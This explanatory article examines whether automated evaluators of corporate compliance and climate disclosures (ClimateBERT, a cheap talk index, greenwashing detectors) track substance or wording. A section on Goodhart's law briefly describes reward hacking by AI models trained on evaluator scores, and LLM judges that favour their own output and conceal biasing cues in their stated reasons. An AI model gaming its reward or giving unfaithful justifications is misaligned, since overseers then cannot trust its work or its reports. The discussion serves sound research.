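# Automated evaluators trained on self-reported compliance documents: do they learn substance or rhetoric?

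## How an evaluator can learn the language of compliance

Companies and other organisations write a great deal about their own conduct. A manufacturer issues a sustainability report, a retailer posts a statement on forced labour in its supply chain, a listed company describes its climate risks in a filing to a regulator, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) publishes a model card describing what a system can do and how the developer tested it. These documents are self-reported, meaning that the party whose conduct is at issue wrote them. Investors, regulators and campaigners cannot read them all, and researchers have built software that does some of the reading. An evaluator is any automated system that assigns a verdict or score to a text or to the party it describes. A normative classifier is an evaluator whose verdict is about whether a norm, such as a law, a standard or a stated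 commitment, has been met.

An evaluator of this kind usually has only the document as input. It may learn to track what companies did or how they write when they want approval, and its scores on an ordinary test can look the same either way.

### One company and its report

A hypothetical cement maker writes in its annual report that it cut emissions from its kilns by 12% between 2021 and 2024 by burning waste biomass instead of coal. A rival writes that it is deeply committed to a low-carbon future. An analyst marks a few thousand paragraphs like these as specific or vague, and an engineer trains a classifier to reproduce the marks. The classifier then labels reports from companies the analyst never looked at, and an investor takes "specific" as a sign that a company is doing what it promised. A published index of vague climate commitments uses a label much like this one.

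Substance is what the company did to its kilns, whatever its report contains. Wording covers the features of the text that can change while the facts stay the same, such as tone, confidence, length and standard phrases. Specificity belongs with wording, because a company can describe a real emissions cut vaguely or publish a precise target for 2040 without having done anything. But a company with a real cut to report finds it easier to write specific sentences, which is why someone might use specificity as a label.

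The analyst's marks are text-derived labels, because the analyst assigned them by reading the document alone. An outcome label comes from evidence outside the document, such as measured emissions, a court finding, or a software test that passed or failed. Outcome labels are scarce in this field. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 61 works relevant to the automated detection of greenwashing, the practice of misleading the public about how environmentally responsible a company, product or person is. It found no dataset of verified cases. A few of the works do use evidence from outside the text. Gorovaia and Makrominas, for instance, compared the reports of environmental violators with those of companies with clean records.

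### How wording gets in

An evaluator can learn the wording of compliance documents before anyone labels any examples. Most text classifiers start from a pretrained language model, which has already been trained to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. For climate reporting, some of that text comes from the companies themselves. *ClimateBert* (2021) describes a model whose developers collected 2,046,523 paragraphs, of which 490,292, or about 24%, came from the climate and sustainability reports of more than 600 companies. The rest came from news articles and research abstracts. A false sentence is as useful as a true one for learning to predict words, so the model learns how companies write without any indication of which ones complied.

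How much harm this does is unclear. Calamai and colleagues found that the gains from pretraining on climate text were often modest, and that general-purpose models stayed competitive after training on the same labelled examples. If specialised pretraining changes the results so little, it is probably not the main source of a bias towards wording. However, general-purpose models have very likely trained on plenty of corporate prose too.

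The labels matter more, because training adjusts a classifier until its output matches the annotators' labels, and annotators who had only the text could judge only by what it showed them. Some labels are even further from what they are supposed to measure. In one part of Climatext, a dataset that Calamai and colleagues review, the positive label nominally means that a sentence is about climate change, but in practice it means that the sentence came from a Wikipedia page on climate change. Their survey also found that simple keyword methods often do surprisingly well on climate tasks, which suggests that much of the signal comes from distinctive vocabulary.

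Machine-learning researchers call a closely related failure shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the objects by position. A test set with the same arrangement could not have exposed this, because a rule based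 on shape would have given identical answers.

Text-derived labels bring a problem that the X-ray case lacks. The hospitals' labels were about pneumonia, and the classifier found a shortcut for matching them. A label such as "specific" describes the writing, so a classifier that applies it exactly as intended, without any shortcut, can still be useless as a guide to conduct.

Authors can also change what they write once they have some idea of how an evaluator scores it. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant can then alter its input, but Jury still wants to classify the original input correctly. Keeping the classifier secret is a weak defence, since its details may leak and outsiders can often work them out from its decisions. The cement maker's communications staff could act as Contestant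 by redrafting the text themselves or having a language model do it. An AI model whose training reward comes from an evaluator can also end up acting as Contestant, without anyone intending it.

### When wording is honest evidence

Wording can still be informative, and economists have a fairly precise account of when it is. The limiting case is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Even cheap talk can be informative, as an example in Farrell and Rabin (1996), *Cheap Talk*, shows. Sally knows her own ability, and a company called Rayco must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability,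 and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between. The sender knows a number and wants the receiver to act as if it were somewhat different. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. Under some further assumptions, messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. A company that wants a good score whatever it did is close to the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless.

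A costly signal, by contrast, can separate capable workers from the rest, but only if it costs the capable workers less. Otherwise everyone invests in it alike. In the main example in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), one group of workers produces 1 unit and another produces 2. An employer who cannot tell them apart pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½. The less productive workers stay away if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive enrol if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the groups perfectly, even though education in the example adds nothing to output.

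Specific writing can be a signal in this sense. A company that metered its kilns already has the figures, while one that did not must gather them or take the risk of making them up. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds that risk to Crawford and Sobel's model. A sender of true type t who claims to be type t′ loses k · C(t′, t), an amount that rises ever faster with the size of the lie. One source of this loss is the chance of an audit and a penalty. Senders lose nothing directly by lying when k = 0, and they come close to telling the truth as k grows very large. For values in between, nearly everyone exaggerates and the receiver discounts accordingly, but senders near the top of the range cluster on the highest claims, where the receiver cannot fully tell them apart.

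A specific claim, such as a 12% cut, raises k because someone with the meter readings can check it, unlike a claim of "deep commitment". Calamai and colleagues note that misleading environmental claims also expose businesses to fines and lawsuits. This protection is only partial. They cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as a case of deliberately manipulated data, but they consider such cases unusual and misleadingly favourable presentation common. A report can be specific and accurate and still mislead by focusing on the one plant that did well.

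### One hundred firms

The evaluator's usefulness depends on how much more often compliers write specific text than non-compliers do. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 50 comply with an environmental standard, and 90% of the compliers and 60% of the others write specific text. An evaluator that identifies specific text perfectly and approves every firm that writes it will approve 45 compliers and 30 others. Of the approved firms, 60% comply, compared with 50% if firms were picked at random, so the wording carries some information. If writing tools then raise the non-compliers' rate to 90% as well, 50% of the approved firms will comply, the same as picking at random.

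| | Before the tools | After the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Compliers with specific text | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Non-compliers with specific text | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Firms that the evaluator approves | 75 | 90 |
| Share of approved firms that comply | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy against the label "specific" | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy against actual compliance | 65% | 50% |

A developer who tested only against text-derived labels would not notice that the false positive rate, the share of non-compliant firms that the evaluator accepts, had risen from 60% to 90%. In general, if a share p of firms comply, and compliers write specific text with probability a and non-compliers with probability b, then the share of approved firms that comply is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). When a equals b, this reduces to p, the base rate. If b exceeded a, approved firms would be less likely to comply than firms overall.

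Something close to this has happened to job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely written applications on Freelancer.com, an online labour platform, fitted the coding jobs they were for. Before large language models (LLMs) spread, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely to the job post helped a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, in a sample where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job, but it no longer did after LLMs spread. In their simulation of a market without written signals, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

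Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that drafts a tailored cover letter in one click. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Tailoring improved most among workers whose earlier letters were poorly tailored. Employers relied more on the platform's reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or job completion.

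Companies have the same kind of tools. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that the AI-modified share of corporate press releases on two large platforms rose to about 15% after ChatGPT's release. The estimate before the release was 2–3%, which reflects false positives. Unlike a cover letter, a sustainability report can lead to a court case if it contains a false figure, which should slow the decline for claims that someone can check. However, employers in Spence's model find out how productive their recruits are and revise their beliefs, and employers on Freelancer.com changed course within a month. A classifier trained on text-derived labels gets no such feedback about companies' conduct, and retraining it on new labels of the same kind would not provide any.

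### Goodhart's law, LLM judges and reward hacking

The collapse in the 100-firm example is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. The paper's adversarial variant covers firms that adapt to the evaluator for their own ends. Its regressional variant needs no adaptation. If a score is true quality plus noise, the highest scorers will tend to have had favourable noise, so their quality will be lower than their scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that selecting hard on a proxy stays useful when extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection becomes useless and then harmful.

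Many newer evaluators have had no training on compliance labels. An LLM judge, for example, is a large language model prompted to grade a text or an agent's work. Earlier research cited in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that such judges' verdicts shift with the order and length of the answers, and that judges tend to favour their own output. *The Silent Judge* (2025) isolates cues of this sort by tagging two competing answers with a supposed source, such as "expert" or "human", or with a date, 1950 or 2025, and recording whether the verdict changes. A faithful judge would ignore the tags. The 2026 study also checked whether judges mention the cue when they justify a verdict. It found that closed commercial models acknowledged the cues less than open-weight models did and were no less biased. A judge's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence that it graded the substance.

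Developers also use evaluators' scores as the reward in training, so the training process itself puts pressure on the scores. This can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the damage as f(1) − f(λ*), where f(λ) is the true reward of a policy trained on a proxy with optimisation pressure λ, from 0 to 1, and λ* is the pressure at which f peaks. The difference is zero if the true reward is still at its best under full pressure, and negative if the policy would have done better with less pressure.

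## A model that measures vague climate commitments in annual reports

Before LLM judges became common, researchers had to train a classifier to grade corporate climate promises automatically. In 2021 Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke built ClimateBERT, a small language model for climate text. They later used it to score more than 14,000 annual reports for vagueness. The score depends only on wording, but they also compared it with companies' emissions and negative news coverage, which gives some evidence of whether the wording reflected what companies did.

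### From general English to three classifiers

ClimateBERT started as DistilRoBERTa, a compact model already trained on general English. Its developers trained it further on climate text from news articles, research abstracts and corporate reports, and added 235 common terms from this text to its vocabulary, including "methane" and "biomass". The model's average loss when predicting hidden words in text held back from training fell from 2.238 to 1.157. Raising e to the power of the loss converts these figures to an uncertainty equivalent to choosing among about nine equally likely words before the further training and about three after it.

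The extra training made the model much better at predicting climate-related text but only slightly better at classifying it. *ClimateBert* reports results as F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged paragraphs that were flagged correctly with the share of paragraphs the model should have flagged that it did flag. At recognising climate-related paragraphs, plain DistilRoBERTa scored 98.6% and the best version of ClimateBERT scored 99.1%.

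To measure vagueness, the developers trained the model further on labelled paragraphs to produce three classifiers. The first identifies paragraphs about climate. The second identifies commitments and actions, a category that covers both future targets and steps the company has already taken. The third, for specificity, separates paragraphs with clear details about the firm from those without. A cement maker's target for 2040 and its completed switch to biomass can therefore get the same labels.

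According to ClimateBert's *Dataset Card for climate_detection*, the labels came from the developers and from students of finance and sustainable finance at the universities of Zurich and Erlangen-Nuremberg. The dataset has 1,300 paragraphs for training and 400 for testing. The *Dataset Card for climate_specificity* lists 1,000 for training and 320 for testing. In the original labelling for climate detection, at least four people read each paragraph. They had to answer yes or no, so an answer given with 70% confidence was recorded the same way as a certain one. The developers settled close votes by discussion.

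Annotators agreed poorly about specificity. Their Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.17, as Calamai and colleagues note in their survey. Alpha equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If the annotators had called half of the paragraphs specific, an alpha of 0.17 would mean that two of them disagreed about 41% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

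Even so, the final labels followed a pattern that classifiers could learn. ClimateBERT reached an F1 score of 77% on specificity and 81% on commitments. A much older method that only counts words reached 75% and 76%, so much of the pattern was in the vocabulary. Because agreement between annotators was low, it is unclear whether the pattern reflects specificity as an investor would understand it or the habits of one small group of annotators.

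### Computing the index

The cheap talk index is the share of a company's climate commitments that are not specific. For company i in year t,

CTIᵢₜ = |COMMITᵢₜ ∩ NONSPECᵢₜ| / |COMMITᵢₜ|,

where COMMIT is the set of paragraphs that contain a commitment or action, and NONSPEC is the set of paragraphs that the specificity classifier rejects. An index of 0 means that every commitment is specific, and 1 means that none is.

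Suppose the cement maker's annual report has 500 paragraphs, of which 40 are about climate. Twenty of those contain a commitment or action, and 8 of the 20 are vague. The index is 8/20, or 0.4. The other 480 paragraphs don't affect it. A company would score 1 if its report had only one such paragraph and that paragraph was vague. A report with no commitments or actions has no score, because the denominator is zero.

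Random classifier errors make companies' scores more alike. If the specificity classifier mislabels 20% of specific paragraphs and 20% of vague ones, a company with a true index of 0.4 will score 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 on average, and a company with a true index of 0.2 will score 0.32. The gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. Random errors would therefore tend to hide a link between vagueness and emissions, and would be unlikely to create one. Errors that depend on a company's writing style are more worrying, because style may vary with size, country or industry, which also affect emissions.

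### Engagement and voluntary disclosure

The main study is *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024). It covers companies in the MSCI World index, a list of large and medium-sized listed firms in developed countries. In a 2022 working-paper version, the sample is 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020. Bingler and colleagues explained in an article for investors that the reports came from the 1,543 companies in the index in January 2021, an average of between nine and ten reports per company. The sample therefore leaves out companies that had failed or dropped out of the index before 2021.

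The researchers chose annual reports partly because they are legally binding, which gives companies a stronger reason to be accurate than they have in sustainability reports. In Kartik's model, this is a higher cost of lying. The reports were still far from precise. Between 2010 and 2020, climate commitments grew by nearly 20%, while vague commitments grew by almost 80% relative to specific ones.

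The study then tested whether companies involved in climate initiatives wrote less vaguely. Climate Action 100+ is a group of investors who press selected companies, mostly very large emitters, to act on climate change. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) published recommendations in 2017 on what companies should report, and companies could voluntarily declare their support. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks companies' emissions targets.

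In slides on the study, Bingler and colleagues report that, after controls for companies' finances, the index was 3.6 percentage points lower for targets of Climate Action 100+ and 3.9 points higher for TCFD supporters. They found no detectable difference for SBTi. For a company with 20 commitment paragraphs, 3.6 points is less than one paragraph. In 2017 to 2020, the TCFD difference fell to 2.5 points, while the Climate Action 100+ difference hardly changed. The p-value for the smaller TCFD difference was 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time if TCFD support had no association with vagueness.

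In the article for investors, Bingler and colleagues wrote that engagement "compels" companies to give specific information. The regressions cannot establish causation, because Climate Action 100+ selects its targets, and a very large emitter may have written detailed climate reports before the investors approached it. In the published abstract, they report only an association.

*Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, an earlier paper by Bingler and colleagues (2022), looked only at the TCFD. It used a previous model of the same name to find text in four categories that the TCFD recommends: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. It covered the annual reports of more than 800 TCFD supporters over six years, including years before the recommendations existed. Disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020, according to a summary by Bingler, Kraus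 and Leippold. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management, where a company can describe committees and procedures. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote little about strategy or about metrics and targets, which investors need to judge how exposed a company is.

The researchers concluded that TCFD support was mostly "cheap talk", meaning that companies declared support without disclosing much more, and that supporters picked the categories that revealed least. The later index does not measure this kind of cheap talk. One weakness of the evidence is that the paper measured how much companies wrote, and a company can disclose its most important emissions figure in one line. The TCFD estimated an increase of 6.0 points, but it counted whether companies disclosed each item and included non-supporters, so the two figures are hard to compare.

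Bingler and colleagues favoured mandatory reporting and pointed to France, where a law had required detailed climate reporting from large financial institutions since 2016. French companies disclosed much more, including on strategy and metrics. This is consistent with the case for mandatory reporting, although France also differs from other countries in other ways.

### Emissions and negative news

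The 2024 study is unusual because it checks a text-derived score against evidence from outside the text. Using emissions data from a commercial provider, the researchers regressed each company's emissions growth on its cheap talk index for the same year. The regressions compare companies in the same sector and year and control for fixed differences between countries. Scope 1 and 2 emissions come from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. Total emissions also include Scope 3, which covers its suppliers and customers. The slides report two versions of the regression for the later period.

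| Period | Emissions | Coefficient on the index | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | Scopes 1 and 2 | −0.098 | 0.38 |
| 2010–2020 | Total | −0.017 | 0.86 |
| 2017–2020, version A | Scopes 1 and 2 | 0.073 | 0.28 |
| 2017–2020, version A | Total | 0.320 | 0.0003 |
| 2017–2020, version B | Scopes 1 and 2 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
| 2017–2020, version B | Total | 0.323 | 0.0005 |

Over the whole period, there was no detectable link between vagueness and emissions growth. From 2017 on, vaguer companies increased their total emissions faster. If the regressions measure growth as a proportion, a coefficient of 0.32 means that a company whose index is 0.1 higher has emissions growth about 3.2 percentage points higher, which would be substantial. Only the later years support the slides' conclusion that "cheap talkers increase emissions more". Perhaps vagueness became a better sign of rising emissions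 once climate reporting was widespread. The difference between the periods could also be partly chance.

The classifiers were not trained on emissions figures, so they cannot have produced this link by learning to match emissions. This link is therefore better evidence than any test score on held-back paragraphs. However, the emissions data are not fully independent of the companies, because companies reported some of the figures themselves. Other figures are estimates, and the strongest result is for total emissions, which include the Scope 3 figures that companies find hardest to measure.

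Emissions growth is also an imperfect measure of a company's conduct. Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026) point out in *Measuring climate credibility?* that a company can lower its emissions by selling a plant, and that a growing company can emit more in total while becoming cleaner per unit of output.

The links with bad news are statistically clearer but harder to interpret. The researchers built a controversy score from RepRisk, a database of negative news. The score reflects how severe, novel and widely reported each environmental incident was. More controversy was associated with a higher cheap talk index, with a coefficient of 0.151 for 2010 to 2020 (p = 0.02) and 0.191 for 2017 to 2020 (p = 0.03). A higher index was also associated with more controversy a year later, with a coefficient of 0.006 in the larger of two samples (p = 0.08) and 0.011 in the smaller (p = 0.01).

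A company may respond to trouble with vague promises, or it may make them while it has problems that journalists uncover later. Exposed companies may also be more prone to both vague promises and controversy. In the same regressions, companies that devoted more of their text to climate also tended to have more controversy the next year, and writing about climate probably didn't cause the incidents.

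None of these regressions includes firm fixed effects, which would compare each company with itself over time. A company that is always vague and always expanding therefore adds to the correlation, even if its emissions never respond to anything its vagueness reveals. Chortareas and colleagues show how much this can matter, using a different index that divides emissions growth by the amount of climate talk in the previous year's earnings calls. When they compared companies within industries, a higher index went with a smaller share of bank debt (coefficient −0.096). When they added firm fixed effects, using the same observations, the coefficient shrank to −0.018 and was no longer significant. They studied debt, so their result does not refute the link between vague commitments and emissions, but it does show that a correlation of this type can mostly reflect lasting differences between companies.

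The index is of little use to an investor judging one company, even if the link is real. The full regression for total emissions in 2017 to 2020, including country, sector and year effects, explained about 7% of the variation in emissions growth.

Other research gives more reason to think that climate talk is informative. In *Do firms walk the climate talk?*, Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues (2024) studied 4,921 companies worldwide from 2002 to 2024. They isolated the part of managers' climate talk on earnings calls that standard company characteristics do not explain, and found that it predicted later cuts in CO₂ emissions. This is consistent with the cheap talk results, because climate talk may be informative on average even if its vaguest part is not.

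### Lowering the score without acting

The cement maker can improve its index of 0.4 without changing its kilns. If it adds details to four of the eight vague paragraphs, the index falls to 4/20, or 0.2. If it keeps the vague paragraphs and adds twelve specific ones about new light bulbs at head office, the index falls to 8/32, or 0.25. If it deletes the vague paragraphs, the index falls to zero. Legal liability discourages false details, but all of these edits can be truthful.

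In their slides, Bingler and colleagues cite companies' habit of adjusting their wording to algorithms as one reason to use a language model instead of a keyword list. Isolated words are less likely to change a language model's output, but its only input is still the text. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025) warn that organisations could use climate classifiers to polish their messaging and appear more compliant.

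The correlations come from reports for 2010 to 2020, before the index was public, so no company could have been writing with this score in mind. On Freelancer.com, tailored applications lost value once tailoring became easy, and specificity in annual reports could lose value in the same way if investors began to reward a low index.

### Retests and later uses

ClimateBERT is now old and very small, and later work has mostly kept its tasks and labels but changed the model. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* retested the commitment and specificity datasets with newly trained models, with LLMs given no labelled examples, and with a simple method that weights words by how distinctive they are. The F1 scores below give each class equal weight, so they are not directly comparable with the original scores.

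| Method | Commitments | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.5% | 48.9% |
| Weighted word counts | 72.7% | 72.4% |
| DistilRoBERTa, trained on the labels | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 67.2% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 64.6% | 76.5% |

Each score has a margin of error of about five points. On specificity, word counts scored close to the trained model even though they ignore word order. The language model's advantage over keywords is therefore smaller than its developers hoped, at least on these paragraphs.

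The two LLMs date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what an LLM could do now. Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek examined 20 of GPT-4o-mini's errors on each dataset and attributed nine of the commitment errors and four of the specificity errors to ambiguous guidelines. For example, the commitment guidelines did not make clear how to label descriptions of company values or existing processes. The trained models may have scored better partly because they learned conventions that the annotators had discussed but never written down. A stronger LLM would not know those conventions either, so it could score low on these labels without misreading the paragraphs.

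*Climate-Eval* (2025), a collection of tests for language models on climate text, includes both tasks. Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, retrained the commitment classifier as the first step in a system for tracking the climate ambitions of public development banks. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) applied the two distinctions to 828 companies listed in the United States and found explicit commitments at 86.5% of them and specific disclosures at 77.6%. With rates this high, a yes-or-no label for each company does little to distinguish between them. The study also found ambitious net-zero targets at some companies classed as having no explicit commitment, which suggests the label can miss the kind of promise it is meant to find.

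## Greenwashing detectors built without verified cases of greenwashing

The cheap talk index measures vagueness, so its developers could ask people to label paragraphs as vague. A greenwashing detector needs examples of claims that misled the public and claims that did not, with evidence for each verdict. Calamai and colleagues found no such dataset in their survey, and they give several reasons. Definitions of greenwashing are vague. The facts that would expose a misleading claim are often elsewhere in the document or in another document. Labelling takes expertise, and anyone who publishes a list of greenwashers risks being sued for defamation.

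Without verified cases of greenwashing, researchers have trained and tested detectors on substitutes. The substitute they choose largely determines what a detector measures, whatever its developers call it.

### Easy topics and hard judgements

Most works in the survey address smaller tasks that might help detect greenwashing. The table shows F1 scores from four of them. The classical methods rely mostly on word counts. The studies calculated F1 in different ways, so comparisons are safer within a row than between rows.

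| Task | Best language model | Classical method |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise paragraphs about climate | 97% | 87% |
| Match an insurer's answer to the survey question | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| Recognise environmental claims in reports | 84.9% | 69.1% |
| Identify the type of excuse for harmful conduct | 68% | 49% |

Calamai and colleagues consider topic detection largely solved, at least on clean test sets. Word counts beat language models on some datasets. On disclosures labelled by TCFD recommendation, weighted word counts scored 0.867 and a fine-tuned ClimateBERT scored 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Word counts fall far behind on other datasets. Keywords reached only 63% at recognising text about biodiversity, compared with about 92% for language models.

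Dependence on vocabulary can also produce odd results. In an example from the survey, ClimateBERT's climate detector labels a sentence about a company producing 10 million solar panels as climate-related, but not the same sentence about computers. For a solar manufacturer, the sentence about panels may just describe the year's output.

The tasks closest to greenwashing have the least reliable labels. Annotators agreed well on whether marketing tweets contained green claims, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, but alpha fell to 0.47 for paragraphs from company reports and 0.17 for specificity. On the excuses task, people scored only 70% against the official labels, and the best model scored 68%. A model built to detect 13 kinds of fallacy in climate articles scored only 29%.

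Even a good classifier can be wrong about most of what it flags when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose one finds 90% of climate paragraphs and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its F1 score is 90%. If only 50 of 1,000 paragraphs are about climate, it will find 45 of them and wrongly flag 95 others, and its F1 score drops to 47%. The flagged paragraphs could still give an analyst some leads, but about two thirds of the flags would be wrong, which is a serious problem if each one is an accusation.

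Many of the surveyed works make these weaknesses hard to see. Only 9% compared their results with random guessing or with always choosing the most common label, and fewer than half included a keyword baseline. Researchers have not tested most proposed signs of greenwashing, such as an overly positive tone, against real cases. One scoring system based on linguistic cues gave a high greenwashing score to a tweet that only invited people to read about a company's commitment to a low-carbon future.

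### Labels from a formula

Some researchers have generated the missing labels themselves. Capetz, Chance and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Language Models to Detect Greenwashing*, did this as a proof of concept. Experts at the University of California, Los Angeles judged whether each of ten paragraphs showed signs of greenwashing. The researchers then described each paragraph with four yes-or-no features. A general sentiment model checked for a positive tone, two ClimateBERT classifiers checked for commitments and specificity, and a simple search looked for hedging phrases from a list that ChatGPT had written. Fitting the features to the experts' verdicts gave

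y = 0.71 · sentiment + 0.14 · commitment − 0.86 · specificity − 0.71 · hedging.

A paragraph counts as a greenwashing risk if 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) exceeds 0.67, which happens when its score, y, is above about 0.708. Only paragraphs that are positive, vague and unhedged can score that high. They score 0.85 if they contain a commitment and 0.71, right at the threshold, if they don't. A paragraph classed as specific scores at most 0.71 + 0.14 − 0.86 = −0.01, and one that is hedged or lacks a positive tone scores at most 0.14.

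This formula tests wording, and it doesn't fit even the ten verdicts very well. Two of the paragraphs had a positive tone and none of the other three features, but the experts gave them opposite labels, so no formula based on these four features could label both correctly. One mentioned "many other risks" that the company had decided not to list, which the experts saw as obfuscation. In the other, which the sentiment model arguably misclassified as positive, a cement company acknowledged its industry's high CO₂ emissions and the damage they could do to its reputation. The researchers tried another formula, based on their own understanding of greenwashing, and it agreed with the experts on six of the ten paragraphs, compared with an average of five for coin flips.

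Capetz and colleagues used the fitted formula to label 1,320 climate paragraphs, and trained ClimateBERT on 1,056 of them to predict the labels. The better version matched the formula's labels on 70.8% of the other 264. They then tested it on reports from three oil and gas companies and three technology companies, where its average accuracy was 86.34% and its average F1 score was 0.67.

These two numbers measure how well ClimateBERT reproduces the formula on paragraphs from six companies. The only human verdicts in the study were the ten used to fit the formula, so neither number measures how often the model finds greenwashing. The gap between them is probably due to a shortage of risky paragraphs, as the researchers suspected. If the formula had flagged 14% of the paragraphs, a model that never flagged anything would also have been 86% accurate.

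The model and the formula both cleared all six companies. The researchers compared this result with emissions data and found that APA, one of the oil companies, emitted far more relative to its revenue than similar companies did. They saw this as a possible sign of error. High emissions are weak evidence either way, because a company can emit a lot and describe its emissions honestly.

### Ratios of promotional words to performance words

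Other researchers compare two kinds of language within a report. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeepGreen*, quote a formula from earlier research:

GW = ΣX / (ΣY + 1).

Here X counts keywords that promote the company as green and Y counts keywords about its actual performance. The added 1 prevents division by zero. If the cement maker's report has 30 promotional keywords and 9 performance keywords, its score is 30/10, or 3. Six more performance keywords would bring the score down to 30/16, or about 1.9, without any change to the kilns. Xu and colleagues point out that the performance described in a report may not be the company's true performance.

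Their own system, DeepGreen, replaces the fixed keyword lists with a large language model. The model picks out green keywords from the environmental section of a Chinese company's annual report. It then judges whether each keyword, in context, refers to a substantive improvement or is only symbolic. The company's score is

GI = X / (X + Y),

where X now counts the substantive keywords and Y the symbolic ones. If the model agreed with the original keyword lists, the cement maker would score 9/39, or 0.23.

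Xu and colleagues checked the model's decisions against labels from students with a background in finance. The best version, which could retrieve extra information from the internet, reached an F1 score of about 90% at separating substantive from symbolic keywords. Giving the model more of the report's own text hardly helped overall, and it made the model's highest-confidence answers less accurate. Deciding what is substantive may therefore require evidence from outside the report. However, the F1 score measures only how closely the model's labels matched the students', and neither set of labels was based on inspecting a factory.

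### ESG ratings as a measure of performance

To bring in performance, Xu and colleagues turned to ESG ratings, which are commercial scores of a company's environmental, social and governance record. Earlier studies had used two scores from rating agencies, one for how much a company discloses (D) and one for how well it performs (P):

GW = (D − D̄)/σ_D − (P − P̄)/σ_P.

Each score is measured in standard deviations from its average. A company that is one standard deviation above average on disclosure and one below on performance gets a greenwashing score of 2.

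DeepGreen also compares a company's disclosures with its environmental performance, but it measures the disclosures with its keyword score, GI. It marks a company as greenwashing if its GI is above the industry average and its environmental score from Huazheng, a Chinese ratings provider, is below average. The flagged companies are therefore ones whose writing looks more substantive than the industry average, and the cheap talk index would probably give many of them a good score.

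The researchers applied this rule to 9,369 annual reports from 3,123 companies for 2021 to 2023, and it flagged 23% of the reports. They then compared the flags with an outcome label, penalties from environmental authorities. Flagged companies were about 6 percentage points more likely to have received a penalty that year. Across the sample, 52% of reports came from companies that had received one.

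This comparison with official penalties is a strength of the study, but it can't show that the text analysis added anything. Poorly rated companies may get more penalties whatever they write, and every flagged company is poorly rated by definition. The main regressions control for debt, profitability and other financial characteristics, but not for the environmental score. The link with penalties could therefore appear even if the keyword score were noise. Comparing poorly rated companies that have high keyword scores with poorly rated companies that have low ones would be more informative. If the ratings agency takes past penalties into account, part of the link is circular.

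Xu and colleagues describe the link as causal. In one argument, they use a company's flag from the previous year to isolate the effect of this year's flag. But lasting differences between companies, such as dirtier plants, can affect both last year's flag and this year's penalties. When they added the previous year's penalties to the analysis, the estimated effect fell from 0.083 to 0.051, which suggests that lasting differences account for a good part of the original estimate.

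They also found no significant link among companies with environmental certificates, and suggest that certificates shield greenwashers from punishment. The estimate was 0.23 for certified companies, with a standard error of 0.19, and 0.30 for the rest. That standard error is large enough that the link might be just as strong for certified companies.

### What ESG ratings reward

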